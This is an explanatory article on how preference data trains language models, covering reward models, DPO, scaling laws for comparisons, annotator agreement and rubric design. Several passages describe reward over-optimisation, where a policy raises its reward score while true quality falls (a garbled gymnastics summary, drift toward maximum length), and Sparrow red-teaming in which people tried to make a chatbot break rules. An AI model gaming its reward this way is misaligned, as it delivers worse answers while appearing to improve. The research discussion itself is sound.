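# Preference data for aligning language models: how rubrics, prompts, annotator training and relabelling affect the gains

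## How preference data trains a language model

Preference data records judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it in the later stages of training a language model, after a first stage that only teaches the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model that predicts text well can still be a poor assistant, because text on the internet contains many evasive, wrong and unhelpful replies. For mathematics and code, developers can often correct this by checking answers against a key or running a test, but no such check exists for whether an explanation is clear or a summary is faithful. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on the subject, Lambert treats preferences as the tool for these cases. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they could not yet write it themselves.

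Training on such judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Collecting the judgments takes a lot of labour. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed thousands of hours of labelling to produce a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. Whether another 65,000 would help as much, and whether a better way of collecting them would change that, depends on how training uses each judgment.

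### From two answers to a reward model

The task in that project was to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain account of the same work, includes a post by an athletic 28-year-old who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. For each post, which served as the prompt, the researchers collected summaries from several sources, including the policy (the language model in training) and the post's own author, and sent them to annotators in pairs. An annotator might see a summary about whether 28 is too late to become a gymnast, paired with one about whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA".

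The annotator needs a rubric, meaning written criteria for what counts as better. In this project the main criterion was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read the post. The San Jose summary does badly on this criterion because the man mentions his city only in passing. The annotator picks the other summary, and the prompt, the two summaries and the label make up one preference pair.

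Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore overstate how much independent judgment it contains.

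The reward model is what turns these labels into something a training algorithm can use. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r. Developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A is chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

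If the two scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring answer is chosen 55% of the time. A gap of 1 raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, because only the gap matters. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention, and Stiennon's team set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

For each pair, training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability that its scores gave to the annotator's choice. If the two gymnastics summaries have equal scores, P is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls to 0.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the chosen summary's score relative to the other's, and does so most strongly when the reward model has them in the wrong order.

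Under the formula, even careful annotators will also disagree sometimes. If the true gap is 0.2, about 45 labels in 100 will favour the worse answer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) represent this disagreement with a noise scale that divides the gap. For a gap of 1, doubling the noise scale from 1 to 2 lowers the share of labels favouring the better answer from 73% to 62%.

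### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the language model, which is called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator takes part in this stage. OpenAI's summarisation project ran a million such rounds using a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons, so any error the reward model learned from those comparisons can affect the policy's training many times.

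Developers therefore limit how far the policy may move. They usually measure this movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over answers that the new policy writes. If the starting model gives two possible answers 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. During training, developers commonly subtract the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the score. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Other work sets a fixed limit on the divergence (a divergence budget). The divergence from best-of-N also counts towards such a budget. It depends only on N and equals log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 for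 4 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Developers can also train the policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact solution to the penalised objective. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Rearranging this gives the reward of an answer as β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels, and developers can calculate the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula from the new and starting probabilities. With β at 0.1, a policy that has made the chosen answer ten times likelier and the rejected one ten times less likely has an implied reward gap of 0.46 and an implied 61% preference for the chosen answer. Direct preference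 optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs with the same penalty as before, and the labels matter just as much as they do with a separate reward model.

Whichever route developers take, they can over-optimise, which means the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model fails on new examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimised model, by contrast, keeps getting better at an imperfect target. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by training policies at increasing strength against one reward model and having annotators judge the results. Summaries improved at first, then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less. One heavily optimised summary of the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees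 start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large fixed reward model instead. They treated its score as the gold reward, the true quality that an ordinary reward model only approximates, and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs that it labelled. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gain initially grows at a rate of α per unit of d, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-N reaches at around 150 samples. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward also rose and then fell, but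 followed a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second formula also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

### Disagreement, noise and bias

The quality of the labels decides how good a target the reward model is, and the most common check on it is agreement, the share of pairs to which two annotators give the same label. Raw agreement flatters the annotators, since two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

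kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The chance level depends on how often the annotators use each label. If both pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38.

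Annotators agree less often than newcomers tend to expect. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who labelled their training data. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers, who had set the criteria, agreed with one another 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 to 0.55. Under an old rule of thumb in computational linguistics, kappa should be at least 0.8, with 0.67 still tolerable. Both datasets fall short of that standard, but they still produced much better models.

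In a 2008 simulation, Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* generated data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels in different ways, trained a neural network on the result and tested it against both the corrupted and the correct labels. Random corruption had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappa, and the network did better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one particular label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing against the corrupted labels then overstated the network's performance, because those labels had the same fault. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8.

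Preference data contains both random and systematic errors. An annotator who clicks on the San Jose summary by mistake adds random noise, which can be reduced by collecting more labels. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. A shared preference for long answers is a systematic error, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it. OpenAI's annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies ended up writing at the maximum permitted length. After a correction for length, the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. The reward model also favoured length more strongly than people did. When edits improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

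Kappa does not distinguish between these errors, and a shared preference for length will raise agreement between annotators. The distinction also matters for over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. If quality and error vary equally, half of any rise in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality never falls as the score rises. True quality did decline in their experiments, so the errors there must break these assumptions. A consistent preference for length or confident phrasing is an obvious candidate.

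### What counts as a gain

Researchers who claim that better data helped may have measured the improvement at any of four places.

- Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues got 72.4% on annotators whose labels had gone into training and 69.6% on annotators whose labels had not.
- Best-of-N quality is how good the kept answers are by some independent standard, such as an answer key or a gold reward model.
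- Benchmark scores of the trained policy come from fixed tests of, say, mathematics, coding or factual recall.
- Human win rate is how often people prefer the policy's answers to those of a baseline. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, the model that it started from.

A gain at one of these places may not carry over to the next. InstructGPT's training raised its win rate but lowered its scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced this loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Reward model accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", has an even weaker link to later results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that it tracks best-of-N quality well but does little to predict the result of PPO once a reward model is reasonably good. *R-Align* (2026)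 reports a correlation of only 0.37 between reward model accuracy and the trained policy's performance on one widely used dataset. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), this is partly because a reward model can rank answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the policy improves very slowly.

Developers have four main ways to get more out of preference data. They write specific rubrics, which replace a general request for the better answer with criteria that different people can apply in the same way. They use diverse prompts so that the labels cover more kinds of request. They calibrate annotators, training and checking them until they share one standard. They also re-annotate pairs that already have labels, using money that could otherwise go towards collecting labels on new answers from the current policy.

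Any of these practices might raise the level of the gain, steepen its slope or lift its ceiling. Suppose that a policy trained on 10,000 pairs wins 60% of comparisons and one trained on 100,000 wins 64%, a slope of 4 points for each tenfold increase in data. (In the summarisation project, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points to reward model accuracy.) A practice that raises both win rates by 3 points, to 63% and 67%, has raised the level. This is equivalent to multiplying the data by about 5.6, but the advantage does not grow as more data is collected. A practice that raises only the second win rate, to 67%, has steepened the slope, and over that range its benefit grows with the amount of data. The ceiling is the win rate that no amount of data will exceed. If annotators share a preference for long answers, that can set a ceiling, because more labels only make the model learn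 the wrong standard more exactly. An experiment at a single dataset size can show that a practice helped, but it cannot distinguish between these three effects.

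## How gains grow with the number of comparisons

G(M) is the gain from M comparisons on one fixed measure. The level is G(M) at a stated M, and the slope is G(10M) − G(M). The ceiling, which some curves lack, is the smallest number that G(M) never exceeds.

Two hypothetical curves both give a gain of 10 points at 1,000 comparisons and 14 points at 10,000. The first is logarithmic and adds 4 points for every further tenfold increase in comparisons, so it reaches 18 points at 100,000 and 22 at a million. On the second, each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before, so the gain is 16 points at 100,000 and 17 at a million, and it never passes 18. A team with only 10,000 comparisons could not tell which curve its gains followed. At 100,000 the curves would differ by 2 points, which a small evaluation could easily miss.

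Researchers often express an improvement as a saving in data, such as reaching the old score with half the comparisons. A saving that is the same at every dataset size raises the score at each size but doesn't raise the ceiling. On the logarithmic curve, making each comparison worth two adds 1.2 points at any size. On the other curve, this advantage halves with every tenfold increase in data, because both methods approach the same 18-point limit. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on how strongly annotators prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer, reports both a higher score and a saving in data. With annotator agreement as the sign of a strong preference, its reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and matched the ordinary score with about 30% fewer pairs, but neither figure predicts the advantage at ten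 times the data.

### Three reasons for a flat curve

When developers say that preference data has plateaued, they may be describing slow logarithmic growth, a true ceiling or a decline through over-optimisation.

Logarithmic growth looks almost flat on an ordinary axis once the number of comparisons is large. On the imaginary logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons adds 1.2 points, and so does going from 1 million to 2 million. A developer who has 100,000 comparisons and buys 20,000 more gains only 0.3 points, and may conclude that more data has stopped helping. Plotting the results against the logarithm of M turns the curve into a straight line, so the developer can read off the gain from the next tenfold increase and decide whether it is worth the price.

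If the gains have a true ceiling, the curve flattens even when the number of comparisons is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Errors that annotators share can cause a ceiling, and so can disagreement, because no reward model can reliably predict labels on which annotators split.

Over-optimisation depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model. In the earlier example of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-N, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which is a distance d of 2. At a distance of 3, the gain is only 0.75. If extra data lowers β to 0.2, the peak gain rises to 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and the gain at a distance of 3 rises to 1.2. Stopping earlier also helps and needs no extra data. Removing one known bias may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization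 in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

### Early measurements

Anthropic published a formula for growth with data in 2022. Its annotators held conversations with language models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The company trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices, and found that their accuracy on held-out comparisons roughly followed

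accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The researchers did not state the base of the logarithm. They used natural logarithms elsewhere in the same work, and on that reading ten times as much data adds 3.5 percentage points and a model ten times larger adds 1.6. If the base is 10, the figures are 1.5 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point, close to the 1.1 points per doubling in OpenAI's summarisation project.

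The formula must eventually fail because it lets accuracy rise above 100%. With natural logarithms and 100 billion parameters, it reaches 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons, but disagreement between annotators would stop the growth long before that. The formula also describes only one kind of data. When Anthropic trained the same range of models on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, performance changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and the researchers could not fit a simple trend.

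Gains from more data can appear in gold reward as well as in accuracy. Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changed with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. More data also reduced over-optimisation. However, the coefficients α and β changed smoothly only with the size of the reward model, and the researchers could not find a simple law relating them to the amount of data.

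The researchers ruled out the possibility that the improvement came only from the extra training steps that more comparisons bring. When they trained the reward model for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, the gold score did not change, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

### An upper bound on the gain

Aouad and colleagues propose the missing law. In their model, the gain Δ satisfies

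Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

with a natural logarithm. The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the average gold reward of the policy's answers minus the average for a policy that chooses without any information about quality.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across possible answers.
- K is the divergence budget.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that any given answer in a large shared pool is a possible answer to the current prompt. It is a simple way to represent how far comparisons from one prompt help with another.

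In the model, each answer in the pool has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. For each new prompt, a random subset of these answers is admissible, and the policy must choose one from that subset. The term min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) means that the divergence budget and the data each limit the gain, and the smaller limit applies. The proof treats the two limits separately.

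The divergence budget limits the gain because very good answers are rare. In a normal distribution, the share of answers more than z standard deviations above the average is roughly e^(−z²/2). A policy that concentrates on a fraction q of its starting policy's answers uses log(1/q) of divergence, so a budget of K lets it concentrate on a fraction e^(−K). If it uses the whole budget on the best answers, z²/2 equals K, and the gain is about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal proof uses an inequality from information theory to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, where σ is the standard deviation. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ.

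The limit from the data follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside the dataset gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers will be admissible for a new prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of m values from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an answer outside the dataset. The upper bound would hold even if the labels gave the exact quality of every compared answer, so noise in the labels does not affect it.

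To show that the upper bound is nearly achievable, the researchers construct a dataset of about √(2M) answers, with one comparison for every pair. For 100,000 comparisons, that means 447 answers, each compared with the 446 others. Without noise, the labels determine the full ranking. With random noise, the researchers rank each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the errors average out as the dataset grows. In the limit of large budgets and datasets, the gain from this design is at least σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Because log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Random noise can therefore delay the gain but does not change how it grows in the long run.

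Suppose that p is 0.1 and the divergence budget is large enough not to matter. The bound then grows as follows.

| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain | Added by the last tenfold increase | Divergence budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3σ | | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 0.64σ | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.5σ | 0.55σ | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 0.49σ | 12.2 |

The bound grows without limit as the number of comparisons increases, but more and more slowly. It is 3.3σ for 1,000 comparisons, and doubling it to 6.5σ would take about 8 billion.

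A fixed budget can also flatten the curve, and a developer may mistake this for another cause. As the last column of the table shows, if a developer collects more data but keeps the budget at 5.3, the bound stays at 3.3σ even with perfect labels. Best-of-N reaches a divergence of 5.3 with about 550 samples but needs about 54,000 to reach 9.9. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget in line with log(pM), which means adding about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data. A smaller increase wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

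The formula also suggests which improvements would last as the number of comparisons grows. Doubling p, so that each comparison is relevant to twice as many prompts, has the same effect as doubling M. It adds 0.21σ to the bound at 1,000 comparisons but only 0.14σ at a million. Raising σ would increase the bound and its slope by the same factor, but better labelling does not change σ, which is the spread of true quality among the answers.

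### Testing the law with a simulated annotator

To test the law, the same researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters both to label the comparisons and to measure true quality (the "gold reward"). They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model and split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For testing, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

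The researchers judged each candidate law by R², the share of the variation in the results that a fitted curve accounts for. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.992 for a curve in √log M, 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M, so they could clearly reject the last two. For the two larger models, the curve in √log M had R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. Results were almost the same when they replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

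The researchers repeated the experiment with random label noise for the two smaller reward models. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The curve kept its shape, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the noiseless runs. This result fits the theory's account of random noise, although the researchers suggest that the curve would need more data to become as clean as it was without noise.

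The evidence for √log M over plain log M is much weaker. In the noiseless runs with the smallest model, log M had an R² of 0.990, and in the noisy ones it fitted slightly better than √log M, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-N. Statistical tests favoured √log M only for the larger models with noiseless labels. The choice of curve affects forecasts: if a developer fits both to the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and extends them to 300 million, the log M curve adds 111% of the gain over the fitted range and the √log M curve adds 85%.

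The experiment also uses no human labels, which limits what it can show about human annotation. One model both labels the answers and measures their quality, so any bias it has towards long or confident answers counts as true quality, and systematic error cannot occur. If human annotators share a bias, gains could reach a ceiling that this law does not include. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the growth may come from the variety of prompts. They also chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer cannot observe directly, so the measured curve is the best case, with over-optimisation already removed.

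The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less of a problem. Gold rewards were skewed for the four prompts that the researchers examined in detail, strongly so for one of them, but the law still fitted the overall results.

### Comparisons without annotators

An experiment without annotators shows how much comparisons can differ in usefulness, although the law counts them all equally. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages of mathematical web text in two. They treated the opening as a prompt, the real continuation as the better answer, and continuations from other passages in the same training batch as worse answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 992 comparisons at no labelling cost.

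Training on 11 million tokens (word fragments) of this text raised the average score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and the score improved steadily as the amount of text grew. But when the researchers cut the text only between sentences, the best gain was 0.8 points. They think this left batches of passages on unrelated subjects, which made the wrong continuations too easy to spot. Cutting in the middle of sentences kept more neighbouring passages together, so the reward model had to make finer distinctions. Larger batches also helped, with gains of 1.0, 6.7 and 7.7 points for batches of 8, 16 and 32 passages.

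The benefit was smaller when the researchers used their reward model to train a policy. A policy of 3 billion parameters improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on a test of competition mathematics. This was about the same as the score with one of two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which were trained on 26 million curated pairs, and lower than the score with the other. But the researchers' reward model had raised the policy's score to 39.9% even before it was trained on the web text, so training on the comparisons accounts for only 2.1 of the 15.2 points gained.

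Reward models can also improve predictably with resources other than preference labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that, given enough data, the loss in an earlier stage of reward model training falls as a power law in model size (R² of 0.989) and in computing power (0.991). These results don't measure how much another human judgment would help.

### Fifteen million forum votes

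The largest test with human judgments uses forum votes rather than judgments collected for training. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The question is the prompt, and the answer with more net votes counts as the better one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair only once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

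For the same number of pairs, the source of the votes changed scores by up to 15.4 points. In a preliminary comparison with 800,000 pairs from each forum, the model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on the first version of RewardBench, while the models trained on Reddit and Quora scored 77.0% and 69.0%. Because the comparison used only one dataset size, it doesn't show how quickly scores rise with more pairs from each forum.

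Growth with the full dataset depended on what the test measured:

- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains an error or misses the question. Loss on these fell as a power law for models of every size, meaning that each tenfold increase in data cut it by roughly the same percentage.
- Objective tests have answers that a key or a program can check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six. The 7-billion one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, while the 72-billion one improved on all of them.
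- Subjective tests compare the model's choices with the preferences of people or of GPT-4. Loss on these soon levelled off or rose, whatever the size of the model.

A plateau in a small model is weak evidence about the data. In the objective results, the same 15 million pairs did not help one model check facts and code but still helped another.

Training on the forum pairs first also improved the results of later training on smaller, purpose-built preference datasets. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on a test of judging code by 8.6 points when the later dataset had about 7,000 pairs, by 2.9 points with 100,000 pairs and by 1.3 points with 800,000. This is the pattern to expect if more data in the later stage gradually makes up for skipping the forum pairs, but the later datasets also differ in their sources.

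The flat results on subjective tests matter most for this kind of annotation, because reward models are hardest to replace where no answer key exists. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to style. Early in training, their model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. As the model learned to rely less on length, its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had won rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, while its accuracy on the others stayed almost unchanged. If the people or models judging a subjective test reward length more than the forum voters do, such a model can score lower on that test as it improves.

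Some of the evidence supports this. After the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one on subjective tests, where there had been little difference before. But the adjusted scores still did not rise with more training data, which the researchers call an open question. The adjustment also made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, a test with trained annotators, written guidelines and consensus checks. Scores were flat there too, so a taste for length and formatting cannot be the whole explanation.

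The measure itself may be partly responsible. Loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a reward model agrees with 65% of the test labels and the two scores in every pair differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.66. If further training triples every gap without changing which response scores higher, the loss rises to 1.10. A reward model that becomes more confident can therefore seem to get worse when the test labels are noisy.

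Another possible cause is a mismatch between the forum and the tests. StackExchange voters mostly judge answers to technical questions, so more of their votes may add little information about what users want from a chatbot. The model kept improving on held-out pairs from StackExchange, which also record human preferences, and Anthropic's reward models kept improving on new labels from its own annotators. The flat curves may therefore reflect the limits of using one group's judgments to predict another's, and they don't establish that predictions of subjective preferences stop improving with more data.

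The researchers' best-of-N results also show how much the point where gains level off depends on the judge. They sampled 256 answers to each question from one language model, used the reward model to pick the best one, and scored the chosen answers on two benchmarks that use a model judge. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the AlpacaEval score peaked after only 0.6 million training pairs, while the Arena Hard score kept rising until 10 million. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed simply to pick the best output from a human perspective, while Arena Hard's is instructed to reason before deciding and to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the judges' instructions may explain only part of the difference.

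## How specific the instructions to annotators are

Written instructions for labelling preference pairs can leave a lot or very little to annotators' judgment. For its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what the two words mean. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. This approach is sensible if loose instructions mainly add random noise, but not if they let annotators share the same mistake.

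### What makes a rubric specific

A rubric is specific to the extent that its written criteria settle which answer wins. A classification from Buyl and colleagues helps to make this exact. For each criterion, they record whether it favours one answer, the other or neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one criterion favours an answer, and no criterion favours its rival.
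- Conflict: two criteria favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" does better on being helpful, for example, while "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts.
- Indifference: no criterion favours either answer.

Specificity is the share of pairs that the rubric settles. Suppose a rubric's rules agree on 50 pairs out of 100, conflict on 20 and favour neither response on 30. Its specificity on those pairs is 50%. If the developer adds a rule that accuracy always outweighs tone, and this resolves all 20 conflicts, specificity rises to 70%. Annotators still decide the other 30 pairs for themselves.

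This calculation assumes that annotators can tell which answer a criterion favours, but often they can't. For example, two careful people may both confidently apply "be helpful" and choose opposite answers.

How specific an instruction is depends on how many pairs it settles, not on its length or its number of criteria. The four-word rule "The shorter answer wins" settles almost every pair, while ten pages on the value of thoughtful answers might settle hardly any. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding criteria reduces indifference but tends to create conflicts, while narrowing criteria reduces conflicts but can leave more pairs that no criterion covers.

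A rubric can be vague even if it was written for a single prompt, as with "explains this user's rash well". A rule such as "an answer with a wrong drug dose loses" is specific, though it applies to thousands of prompts. Some projects give annotators both general and prompt-specific guidelines. In *Cheems* (2025), which covers building Chinese reward models, the prompt-specific guidelines explain how to balance the criteria for the task and give detailed examples.

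Finally, a specific rubric can be wrong. "The shorter answer wins" would be a terrible standard for most medical questions.

### Applying a standard or giving a view

Before writing a rubric, a developer has to decide whose standard the labels should express. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one standard set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view, much as they would in an opinion survey. Specific rubrics belong to the prescriptive approach.

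In prescriptive annotation, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can correct either. In descriptive annotation, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, which is what the developer wanted to record, so a low kappa does not show that the annotators did poor work.

For preference data, prescriptive instructions suit questions where the developer can state and defend a standard, such as factual accuracy, a safety policy or whether an answer follows the requested format. Descriptive instructions suit questions where users reasonably differ, such as humour, bluntness or how much detail to give.

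Descriptive annotation is expensive to do properly, though, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One study they cite collected labels from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. The developer also has to keep the individual labels, because a majority vote discards minority views. But an ordinary reward model can't make much use of them, since it gives each answer a single score. If half of users prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the two answers get the same score, as they would if users had no preference.

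If a dataset has loose instructions and one label per pair, its annotators aren't applying a stated standard, and there are too few labels to show how their opinions differ on each pair. Röttger and colleagues call this "an undesirable middle ground". A developer can avoid it by giving annotators a fixed rule for errors and safety and letting them choose freely between answers that pass.

### One medical question under three rubrics

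A user might ask whether an adult can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together. A short response says that most adults can if they stay within the limit for each drug. A much longer response agrees, explains how both drugs work and lists their side effects, but gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 8 grams. Annotators should prefer the short response, because the usual adult limit is 4 grams and 8 could damage the liver.

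Annotators might judge this pair under any of these rubrics:

- Vague: choose the more helpful answer.
- Safety: check every dose against a reference. An answer with a dangerous error loses to one without. Compare completeness only if this doesn't decide the matter.
- Coverage: count how many of these topics each answer covers: how the drugs work, doses, side effects and when to see a doctor. The answer with more topics wins.

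Under the vague rubric, some annotators notice the dose and others reward the detail. The other two rubrics leave them little room for choice. The figures below are invented but plausible, and are based on annotators working independently.

| Rubric | Annotators who choose the correct answer | Chance that two annotators agree | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 52% | 32% |
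| Safety | 95% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Coverage | 5% | 90.5% | 0.1% |

The safety and coverage rubrics produce identical agreement but differ in validity, meaning how well the labels match true quality. A developer can check validity only with outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's review of a sample. The coverage rubric is worse than the vague one because its labels are more often wrong and the developer no longer sees the low agreement that would have been a sign of a problem.

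### Splitting one judgment into several

Developers were replacing the general question "which is better?" with narrower ones well before the current interest in rubrics. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow, such as not making threats, and asked annotators about each rule separately. Annotators tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule in conversation, then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on these judgments and another on ordinary preferences between replies, and used both to train the policy. When people tried to make the final system break a rule, it did so 8% of the time.

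In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each passage of a long answer that contained a problem and record the kind of problem, such as irrelevance or a factual error. Each kind had its own reward model, so the policy could lose reward for one false sentence without losing it for the whole answer. On the paracetamol question, an annotator would mark only the dose.

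NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) has annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With separate ratings, the long medical answer can score high on verbosity and low on correctness. A developer who doesn't want to reward length can then give verbosity no weight.

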